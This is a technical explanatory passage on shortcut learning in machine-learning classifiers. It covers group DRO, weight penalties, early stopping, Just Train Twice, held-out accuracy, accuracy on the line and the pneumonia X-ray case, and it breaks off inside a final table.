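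The main network then trains with the logarithms of these predicted probabilities added to its scores. Suppose the held-out prediction for a photograph of a cow on sand is 90% camel and 10% cow. This puts "cow" behind by log 9, or about 2.2, and the network has to make up the difference to classify the photograph correctly, so exceptions produce a larger loss. For a cow on grass, the held-out prediction already favours "cow", so the network has less to learn from the background.

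The next table gives worst-group accuracies. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and the shortcut is negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. Group DRO, the comparison method, minimizes the loss on the worst group and requires a group label for every training example.

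| Method | Group labels available | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | None | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| Memorization-aware | None | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% |
| ERM | Validation data | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Memorization-aware | Validation data | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |

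With group labels for the validation data, the new method slightly outperformed group DRO on all four datasets while using less information. On Waterbirds, minority images had higher estimated memorization scores than majority images under ERM. Under the new method, the scores were lower overall and similar across groups.

These results don't establish the direction of causation. A network that has learned to recognize birds no longer needs to store the exceptions, so less memorization could be a consequence of learning the core feature. The method also gives the exceptions more influence on training, which could help for reasons unrelated to memory. Two other methods in the same comparison did better on Waterbirds, at about 90%. They work by correcting the network's scores or giving more weight to examples it predicts poorly.

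The method of You et al. is open to a similar doubt. After ordinary training, they trained the network further so that its internal features would match those of a copy without its most important channels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9%. But they also switched to a squared-error loss. With the usual loss, the same procedure reached only 71.3%, so more than half of the gain depended on the change of loss, which is unrelated to the channels.

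Nanfack and Belilovsky tested example-tied dropout on five datasets without group labels, and it improved on ordinary training on all five. Worst-group accuracy rose by between 2 points, on chest X-rays, and 20 points, on Waterbirds. On CelebA it rose from 69.1% to 75.6%, far less than the rise from 45% to 80% within a single network, because the ordinary training was better tuned and so a stronger baseline.

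A recent proposal changes the data and leaves the training method alone. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, choose a small subset of the training examples with the help of an estimate of Feldman's memorization score, based on how large each example's loss is over the course of training. A single score per image turned out to be misleading. An ordinary bird on an unusual background can look harder than a strange bird on a familiar one, because networks learn the background first. In their analysis, this happens when

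(2α − 1) × strength of the shortcut > strength of the core feature

where α is the share of majority examples. At the 95% in Waterbirds, the shortcut has to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature. Early in training, every minority example then has a higher expected loss than any majority example, whatever the bird looks like.

Fazla and Hashemi separate the two kinds of difficulty by training one model that concentrates on the shortcut and another that learns what the first missed, then scoring every image with both. They used these scores to choose 10% of Waterbirds, and ordinary training on that subset raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33 points. Such a subset, like Sagawa and colleagues' balanced samples, can weaken the correlation in the data as well as reduce how much the model has to memorize.

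The methods in this section all change how the whole network trains or what it trains on. A simpler procedure in Nanfack and Belilovsky's comparison takes a normally trained network and retrains only its final layer on the validation images. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 89.0%. The final layer can only combine features that the earlier layers compute, so the network must have been able to recognize the birds before the retraining. Part of that ability probably came from earlier training on ImageNet. But fitting the exceptions had not removed it, and the main problem was that the final layer gave too much weight to the background.

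## Whether regularization and early stopping reduce reliance on shortcuts

The two most common remedies for overfitting, a penalty on squared weights and early stopping, should reduce shortcut learning if it is a form of overfitting or does its harm through memorization, but there is no particular reason to expect them to help if it is a separate failure. Most of the evidence suggests that it is separate, since on their own both remedies tend to leave a model at least as dependent on its shortcut as before. They can help a great deal, though, when the training objective also gives extra weight to the groups on which the shortcut fails.

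### Why both tools work against wrong labels

Suppose again that fifty of the 1,000 cow and camel photographs have random wrong labels. One rule about shape fits the other 950. To fit the fifty as well, a network needs a separate adjustment for each, based on details of that photograph. Each adjustment makes the weights larger but lowers the loss on only one photograph in a thousand, so a strong enough penalty on the weights increases by more than the loss falls. The shape rule also adds to the penalty, but it lowers the loss by more because it applies to hundreds of photographs.

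Early stopping works against label noise because networks fit most of the correct labels before the wrong ones. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random and trained a standard image network on them. For a while, the network predicted the true label for many images whose training label was wrong, but with further training it learned to repeat the wrong labels.

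They also proved that a linear classifier goes through the same two phases, so the effect isn't limited to deep networks. As before, the correct labels dominate training at first because there are more of them, but their influence fades as the classifier fits them. Each label's influence is proportional to its distance from the predicted probability, so the 50 wrong labels outweigh the 950 correct ones once the classifier gives the true class a probability above 95%. The proof assumes slightly fewer dimensions than examples, which is still enough dimensions for the classifier to eventually fit every wrong label.

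### Why a shortcut survives both

The background predicts the correct label for 900 of the 1,000 photographs, so training gives it weight for the same reason it gives weight to shape. This happens early in training. When every prediction is still 50%, all 1,000 photographs raise the weight on shape, while 900 raise the weight on the background and 100 lower it. If the two features have the same scale, the first update raises the weight on the background by 80% as much as the weight on shape.

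Many shortcuts have a further advantage because they account for more of the variation between inputs than the core feature does. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* gives the example of a coloured version of MNIST in which colour matches the label for 90% of images. Colour accounts for about 25% of the variation between images and the digit class for about 17%, and the network learned colour first.

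Fazla and Hashemi show that if the shortcut is strong enough, early training raises the expected loss on minority examples, the exceptions to the shortcut, above log 2 (about 0.69). A model that gives both labels a probability of 50% has a loss of log 2, so a network stopped at this point does worse on the exceptions than an untrained one.

A penalty can create reliance on a shortcut where there would otherwise be none. Ridge regression, a linear method for predicting a number, shows how. It minimizes the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Suppose that the core feature and the shortcut feature both have mean 0 and variance 1, that their correlation is 0.8, and that the label equals the core feature. With unlimited data, the best weights satisfy

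(1 + λ) · w_core + 0.8 · w_shortcut = 1

0.8 · w_core + (1 + λ) · w_shortcut = 0.8

Solving for the weights and dividing one by the other gives

w_shortcut / w_core = 0.8λ / (1 + λ − 0.64)

| λ | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

Without a penalty, the model puts no weight on the shortcut. A penalty on the squared weights makes it spread its weight over both features, because the squares of 1 and 0 add up to 1, while the squares of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 0.5. Splitting the weight equally adds an average squared error of only 0.1, since the two features mostly agree. At λ = 1, the penalized model has an average squared error of 0.18 on data from the same source, and of 0.64 if the correlation between the features reverses to −0.8. The model without a penalty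 has no error in either case.

The ratio in this example never exceeds 0.8, so if each feature were +1 or −1, the core feature would determine the prediction whenever the two disagreed, as in Li's theorem about a perfect core feature. But if the shortcut feature is on a scale ten times as large, the penalty on using it is a hundred times weaker. At λ = 0.5, the shortcut then contributes about 1.1 times as much to the prediction as the core feature does, and it determines the prediction when they disagree. A penalty on weights thus favours features that need only small weights, whether or not they are reliable.

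### The penalty with the best held-out score

The model in the ridge example is perfect without a penalty, so nobody would use one there. Developers use penalties when data are limited and labels are noisy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses ridge regression in this more realistic setting.

One measure of a model's reliance on backgrounds uses composite images that combine the object from one photograph with the background from another, unrelated photograph. Reliance is the covariance between the model's output on these images and the label of the photograph that supplied the background. It is zero if the model ignores backgrounds.

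They prove that the penalty that minimizes i.i.d. test loss lies in a range where reliance is positive and still rising with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on i.i.d. validation data will therefore tend to choose one that makes the model rely on the shortcut more than a weaker penalty would. The result uses formulas for loss and reliance that become accurate as the dataset and the number of dimensions grow, and it needs several assumptions:

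- The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, with half of the input numbers describing the core feature and half the shortcut.
- The label is a weighted sum of the core numbers plus random noise.
- The core numbers all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other.
- There are more examples than input numbers, by a margin that depends on the label noise and on the correlations between inputs.

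With no penalty, reliance is zero on average, because the only errors in the weights come from label noise unrelated to the shortcut. As the penalty grows from zero, test loss falls at first because the model fits less of the noise, while reliance rises for the reason given in the ridge example. The proof shows that test loss starts to rise again before reliance peaks.

In the ridge example, reliance by this measure equals 0.8 times the shortcut weight, which peaks at λ = 0.6. Beyond that point, reliance falls, but only because the penalty shrinks all predictions towards zero. The ratio of the shortcut weight to the other weight keeps rising.

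For many independent pairs of features like the two in the ridge example, the condition requires at least 20 examples per input dimension when there is little label noise, and about 560 when the noise has the same variance as the signal. MNIST with three colour channels has about 30 examples per dimension, and CIFAR-10 has about 17. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the trade-off may well exist in these datasets, but only experiments can show whether it does.

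Bombari and Mondelli ran such experiments. On a coloured version of MNIST, with mostly blue zeros and mostly red ones, increasing the penalty lowered test loss and raised reliance on colour over a range around λ = 0.1. Reliance kept rising until the penalty reached about 10. On CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks, they kept the penalty fixed and made the backgrounds harder or easier to learn. Easier backgrounds increased reliance on them and lowered i.i.d. test loss. This second experiment supports the idea that a shortcut is useful on i.i.d. data, but it doesn't test the effect of the penalty.

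Turning the penalty off doesn't help in a large network. When Bombari and Mondelli trained an overparameterized two-layer network on the same two image tasks, it relied heavily on the shortcut even with almost no penalty. They explain this with a simplified network whose first layer stays random. They prove that, when this network is wide enough, its predictions match those of ridge regression with a penalty above zero, even if the developer sets the penalty to zero. The size of this built-in penalty depends on the type of unit in the network. In a simulation, it was about 0.05 with one common type and about 0.005 with a nearly linear one, and the network with nearly linear units showed almost no reliance on the shortcut.

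### When the objective counts minority errors

Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019 that strong penalties and early stopping can greatly improve worst-group accuracy, which seems to contradict the discussion above. They compared ordinary training with group DRO, which raises the weights of high-loss groups during training. The strong penalties were 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times the default on CelebA. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

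| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default penalty, full training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Under group DRO, both tools helped, and on CelebA they more than doubled worst-group accuracy. Under ordinary training, both made it worse.

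The ERM results on CelebA are some of the best evidence that overfitting and shortcut learning are separate. With the default penalty, training accuracy on the worst group was almost 59 points higher than test accuracy. The strong penalty reduced overfitting as intended, cutting this gap to less than 3 points and raising average test accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8%. But test accuracy on the worst group fell, because the network now misclassified most of that group's training examples too.

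The cows and camels example shows why the objective matters. Suppose a penalty limits a model to either the background rule, which is wrong on 10% of all photographs, including every exception, or a rough shape rule, which is wrong on 15% of each group. ERM minimizes average error, so it favors the background rule. Group DRO minimizes the error of the worst group, which is 100% under the background rule and 15% under the shape rule, so it favors shape. Without the penalty, the model can memorize the photographs that either rule gets wrong. Both options then have zero training error in every group, so neither objective favors shape.

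Whether a penalty helps therefore depends on whether the objective already penalizes errors on the minority and on whether the model could otherwise fit every example. Bombari and Mondelli's ridge model minimizes average loss and has too few weights to fit its noisy labels, so training favors the shortcut, as it does in the ERM networks with a strong penalty. The results described earlier for small models trained on reweighted data fit the same pattern as group DRO with a penalty.

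This also limits what we can conclude about memorization from the group DRO results. Preventing the network from memorizing the exceptions was necessary for a large gain on CelebA, but not sufficient. Under ERM, the same penalty prevented memorization, and the network failed to fit the exceptions.

The results vary between tasks. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, early stopping raised worst-group accuracy under group DRO from 66.4% after full training to 77.7%, but a stronger regularization penalty did not help. Giving the groups equal weight, a simpler way to penalize errors on minority groups, worked well on the two image datasets when Sagawa and colleagues also tuned the regularization penalty and stopping time, reaching 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training.

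Some ordinary overfitting remained under group DRO. In the Waterbirds network with a strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a constant divided by the square root of the group's size to each group's loss, which increases the loss more for smaller groups. This made training concentrate on the groups most likely to overfit and raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

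A later experiment suggests that the weight penalty can matter more than the part of the objective that targets the shortcut. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) compares methods that penalize a model for using parts of an input that someone has marked as irrelevant. On a dataset called DecoyDERM, worst-group accuracy for most of these methods depended strongly on the weight penalty and hardly at all on how many examples were marked. One method, which penalized use of the marked parts very strongly, was unaffected by the weight penalty and failed only when no examples were marked. Because all of these methods are designed to discourage the shortcut, the result is weak evidence about the effect of a weight penalty in ordinary training.

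### What gradient descent leaves behind when it stops

The early-stopped ERM network on Waterbirds classified only 6.7% of its worst group correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Nagarajan and colleagues identify one reason that stopping early favours a shortcut, and call it statistical skew. It is separate from the geometric skew described earlier and occurs even when the classifier that training would eventually reach ignores the shortcut.

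They return to their four-point version of the cows and camels, in which the core feature always equals the label. Let the shortcut match the label with probability p. The loss on an example with margin m is e^(−m), and training starts with both weights at zero. If training proceeds in very small steps for a time t, one can solve for the weights exactly:

w_core = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

w_shortcut = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

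The shortcut weight rises quickly and levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.1 when p is 0.9, and training never removes it. The core weight keeps growing, but only in proportion to the logarithm of training time, because the loss and its slope shrink as the margins increase. The next table gives the shortcut weight divided by the core weight.

| Training time | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
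| 10 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a more general version for linear classifiers. If the data have no geometric skew, the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's falls in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and it starts higher when the correlation is stronger. Halving the ratio requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million.

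The ratio in the table is always below 1, so the classifier gets all four combinations right at any stopping time. The remaining weight on the shortcut can cause errors when the shortcut is stronger in new data than in training. At a ratio of 0.89, a reversed shortcut 13% stronger than in training is enough to change the answer.

To test whether the effect occurs in real networks, they built a control dataset that contained every image twice, once with a shortcut that matched the label and once with one that didn't. The shortcut was an extra channel for MNIST and a coloured line for CIFAR-10. In a second dataset, they duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Networks trained on the second dataset were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut. Geometric skew can't explain the difference, because copying an image doesn't change which classifiers fit the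 data or how large their weights must be. Memorization can't easily explain it either, since both datasets contained the same distinct images.

Early stopping helps when some labels are wrong, because a network gets worse once it has learned the general patterns and starts to fit the errors. When a shortcut comes from statistical skew, stopping early leaves the network relying on it more, since extra training slowly reduces the shortcut's share of the prediction. But extra training also gives a real network time to memorize the exceptions, so training for longer doesn't reliably fix the problem.

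### Using an early-stopped model to find the exceptions

The tendency of early-stopped models to fail on exceptions can be useful. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use it to find minority examples without group labels for the training data. Their method has two stages:

1. Train a network by ERM for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data), and collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
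2. Train a second network on the full dataset, with each of those examples repeated many times.

The first network has to stop early because a fully trained one would make almost no training errors to collect. On Waterbirds, the collected errors included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These images made up 19.1% of the collected errors, compared with 1.2% of the training data. On CelebA, the collected errors included 94.7% of the blond men.

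| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

The gains came at some cost in average accuracy, which fell from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

The method seems to work because it gives the second network more images from the groups on which the first network failed, not because the particular images it collects are unusually hard. When the researchers replaced each collected Waterbirds image with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. One of the groups overrepresented in the collected set, waterbirds on water, fits the shortcut. It was probably overrepresented because waterbirds are rare in the training data, and leaving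 it out lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points.

On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first network stopped training after 40 to 60 epochs and less well outside that range. It also worked better when the collected set stayed fixed. When the researchers updated the set every 20 epochs with the second network's current mistakes, worst-group accuracy was 72.1%, no better than ERM.

A developer can find good settings only by measuring worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation data. When settings were chosen by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Liu and colleagues note that tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker penalties and longer training. But a small labelled set can be enough. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 86.9% with a tenth of the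 validation set (119 images), though it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth.

### Whether small batches favour the core feature

The small random batches in stochastic gradient descent make its updates noisy, and many researchers regard this noise as a mild form of regularization. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) makes the stronger claim that small batches lead a network to learn the core feature, while updates computed from the whole dataset lead it to learn the shortcut.

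In this argument, training is a game between examples. Each example's strategy is to push the network towards either the core feature or the shortcut, and its payoff is the resulting drop in its own loss. The payoff is larger when the rest of the batch pushes in the same direction, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

If only ten of 1,000 examples push towards the core feature, they are 1% of the examples in an update from the whole dataset, so the shortcut dominates the update and they benefit little from it. In batches of ten, they make up at least 10% of any batch that contains one of them. This larger share can be enough for other examples to start pushing towards the core feature too. Under the paper's assumptions, every example ends up pushing towards the shortcut with full-dataset updates, and towards the core feature with small batches.

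The experiments used coloured MNIST, with colour matching the label 90% of the time. Two networks reached 100% training accuracy, one trained on the whole dataset at once and the other in batches of 128. Test accuracy on i.i.d. data was 97.10% for the first and 98.06% for the second. A rule based on colour alone would get 90%, so both networks had learned a good deal about the digits. The one-point difference between them is little evidence of how much each relied on colour. The networks' responses to individual images are more direct evidence. They separated the images mainly by colour after full-dataset training and mainly by digit class after small-batch training. A measure of shortcut bias also fell as batches got smaller, but rose when the researchers added random noise to the images.

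The theory makes strong assumptions. It requires a network that already contains two separate parts, one for each feature, and its batches only approximate real ones. According to the paper, a shortcut learned thoroughly at the start may also be very hard to reverse, whatever the batch size.

Small batches do not always prevent reliance on shortcuts. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network learned from small batches of new examples, yet its accuracy on exceptions to the shortcut tended to 0% when those exceptions were rare enough. Sagawa and colleagues also trained their ERM networks in small batches, and the CelebA network still misclassified more than half of the blond men.

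## What held-out accuracy can and cannot reveal

Developers usually choose penalties, stopping times and batch sizes by comparing accuracy on i.i.d. held-out data. High accuracy there is good evidence that a model has not overfitted, even on test sets that researchers have reused for years, but it is much weaker evidence against shortcut learning. On many pairs of datasets, models with higher i.i.d. accuracy also do better on shifted data, but this relation can disappear or reverse when the shift breaks the link between the label and a cue that the models rely on.

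### Estimating, choosing and predicting

Developers use held-out data to estimate a model's error, choose between models, and predict how a model will perform in other settings. A score can be reliable for one of these purposes and misleading for another.

Held-out accuracy is most safely used to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from the same source. If developers finish a model before testing it on 10,000 held-out images, the measured accuracy will be within about 1 percentage point of the true accuracy 95% of the time, however complicated the model is.

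Choosing between models is riskier, because the best score may be due to luck, as with the best of the 1,000 irrelevant features described earlier. On 10,000 test images, such luck adds less than 2 percentage points, but the error grows if the developer uses the scores of old models to build new ones. For example, a developer could take 1,000 models that guess at random between two equally common labels, reverse the answers of each one that scored below 50%, and have them all vote on every image. The vote would get about 60% of these test images right, but still only 50% of new ones. For this reason, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

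Predicting accuracy elsewhere requires an assumption about how the new source resembles the old one, and no random split can check that assumption.

### Years of testing on the same images

By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade, and had often tuned their models on those images too. To find out how much this had inflated the scores, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each benchmark in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They drew images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

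Chance in drawing the new images could explain only one or two percentage points of the drop in accuracy. The rest meant either that the models had overfitted to the old test images or that the new images differed systematically from the old ones. Recent models lost the least accuracy, although overfitting should have hurt them the most because they came after more years of tuning. The ranking of the models also hardly changed.

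Recht and colleagues illustrate how a harder test set could produce this pattern. Each model has a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, and the model labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Making all images harder by the same amount raises μ, which lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) equally for every model. The last column of the next table shows each CIFAR-10 model's accuracy after subtracting 0.45, a value chosen to fit, from its Φ⁻¹(accuracy).

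| Model | Original test set | New test set | Predicted from harder images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

A single number accounts for all five drops to within half a point, and the newest models show no extra loss to attribute to tuning.

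Small choices in data collection can make a test set much harder or easier. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues asked crowd workers to pick out the images that belonged to a given class, and recorded how often workers picked each image. The researchers used these frequencies to build three new test sets, all with correct labels. Accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when workers had picked the new images 73% of the time on average, 3.2 points lower at 85%, and 2.1 points higher at 93%. But workers picked the original images 71% of the time, so selection frequency can't explain the whole 11.8-point drop.

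The experiment did not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount. Testing for this requires a second test set from exactly the same source, which competition organizers often have. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied about a hundred Kaggle competitions, where entrants see their scores on one part of the test data and the organizers keep another part hidden. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that the scores entrants saw predicted the ranking on the hidden data remarkably well.

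In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned models on test data. For each of eight models on five benchmarks, they tried 30 random settings per run and picked the best one using either validation data or test data. Tuning on the test data raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a language task with far fewer examples. For 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When every model was tuned on the test data, the rankings stayed the same except for two swaps between models that were practically tied. When only one model was tuned this way, it moved up in the ranking in 18 of the 40 combinations.

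Random search makes little use of earlier scores, so this is a milder test than the vote among guessing models. Still, reusing a test set typically seems to inflate accuracy by a point or two, and by less when the test set is large.

### Accuracy on the line

The ranking of image models survived the move to new test sets, even though their scores did not. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked whether this also happens under larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to modern networks, and plotted each model's i.i.d. accuracy against its shifted accuracy, with both on the Φ⁻¹ scale used above. On many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line:

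| Training data | Shifted test data | R² of the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a later reproduction | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The new test set of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 (worst region) | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places | 0.881 with pretraining, 0.536 without |

(R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains.)

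Changing the weight penalty, the length of training or the amount of i.i.d. data moved a model along the line but not off it. If this were true of every shift, a developer could ignore shifted data and aim for the best i.i.d. score.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, models decide whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the shifted test data come from a hospital outside the training set that stains its slides differently. Among models with 95% i.i.d. accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

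Their theoretical explanation for the line helps to show when to expect exceptions. The two classes are clouds of points around opposite means in d dimensions. In the new source, the means are α times as far apart, the noise is γ times as large, and the means also move in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained on the old source,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(i.i.d. accuracy)

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The random movement has little effect because, in many dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with the one direction that the classifier uses. A reversed shortcut is a different kind of shift. It moves the data along a direction that the classifier has learned to use, so there is no reason for its effect to average out. Miller and colleagues note that the line can also break if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction.

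### When better i.i.d. accuracy comes with worse shifted accuracy

In principle the relation can even be negative, as in Li's two-feature model, where the rule with the best i.i.d. accuracy did worst once the shortcut reversed. Large studies almost never reported this in real data. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that the studies compared the wrong sets of models. ("ID" and "OOD" stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, that is, i.i.d. and shifted.)

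They started with ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random starts. For each network, they retrained only the final layer with ten random seeds and saved a version after each of ten epochs, which gave 1,000 models. They also trained final layers in sets of 24, with an added penalty that pushed the layers in each set to use different features.

In nearly all of the ten networks, further training slightly raised i.i.d. accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern was clearer in the models trained with the penalty, which covered a wider range. Their shifted accuracy rose with i.i.d. accuracy, peaked and then fell. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the last-epoch versions of all ten networks together, the trade-off was no longer visible. These models had similar i.i.d. accuracy but widely varying shifted accuracy, much as an earlier study had found.

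They found negative relations on four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, where this is unsurprising, because worst-group accuracy measures performance exactly where the background misleads. Another asked models to sort abstracts of research papers by subject, with papers from different periods in training and testing. Nobody had built a shortcut into that dataset. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how common such cases are. (Label noise can also turn a positive relation into a negative one.)

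Two later papers question whether the straight lines were good evidence that shortcuts are harmless. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the benchmarks with a straight line don't contain the shifts that would expose a harmful shortcut. If cows stand on grass in the shifted photographs too, relying on the background will raise accuracy on both the original and the shifted photographs.

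*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a positive relation between i.i.d. and out-of-distribution accuracy over a whole test set can hide a negative one in part of it. The paper's method searches a shifted test set for examples on which models with better i.i.d. accuracy do worse. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average accuracy there was high. A model that is 2 points worse than its rivals on 75% of patients and 10 points better on the rest, for instance, is still 1 point ahead on average. A search designed to find such examples will usually find a few by chance, so the size of the subset matters more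 than whether one is found.

### What this means for choosing a model

Choosing the model with the best i.i.d. score is also the right choice for the new source if the two accuracies are positively related, but it discards the best candidates if they are negatively related. The developer can't tell which case applies from i.i.d. data alone.

The limits of held-out accuracy affect research as well as practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a training method meant for shifted data is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They compared nine methods on seven collections of datasets under three such rules, which chose settings by accuracy on the training sources, on a source left out of training, or on the test source itself. With careful tuning, ordinary training did as well as any specialized method. Choosing by accuracy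 on the training sources has since become common, and Teney and colleagues object to it. A method that gives up some i.i.d. accuracy to gain accuracy on shifted data can never win under this rule, so a study that uses the rule can't show whether such methods exist.

Choosing by accuracy on minority groups avoids this problem, and made a large difference to the two-stage method of Liu and colleagues. But these groups can be too small to give reliable scores. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group-based validation accuracy consistently overestimated test accuracy and sometimes pointed to the wrong settings. The study mentions minority groups of only two validation examples. A model that guesses between two labels has a 25% chance of getting both right. Among twenty such models, at least one almost certainly will,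 and a developer who chooses it for that score overfits to the validation data while trying to avoid a shortcut.

Another idea is to predict a model's accuracy on a new data source from unlabelled examples, for instance from how confident the model is on them. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested many such methods and found that they fail on datasets with strong spurious correlations, where developers most need them. Testing one category at a time removed the correlation, and the predictions then ranked models fairly well again.

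The most defensible procedure uses separate data for each step. I.i.d. accuracy can rule out models that have clearly overfitted. The choice among the rest should be based on labelled data in which the suspected cue fails to predict the label, with enough examples in each group. The final estimate should come from data not used to make that choice.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

The pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new patients from both and on patients from a hospital network in Indiana. They took the usual precautions against overfitting by keeping all of a patient's scans on the same side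 of the split and stopping training when validation loss no longer improved.

The performance measure was AUC, the probability that the network gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals that supplied its training data and 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

Much of the inside score came from recognizing the hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH scans, so predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans, which shows that the images contain this information but doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used it. However, the pneumonia network's AUC fell to 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients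 alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone, about the same as for networks trained on just one of the hospitals (0.802 and 0.750). The higher combined score therefore came from comparing patients at different hospitals. Splitting the test results by hospital would have revealed this without any data from Indiana.

Zech and colleagues tested the cause directly by drawing new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

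| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
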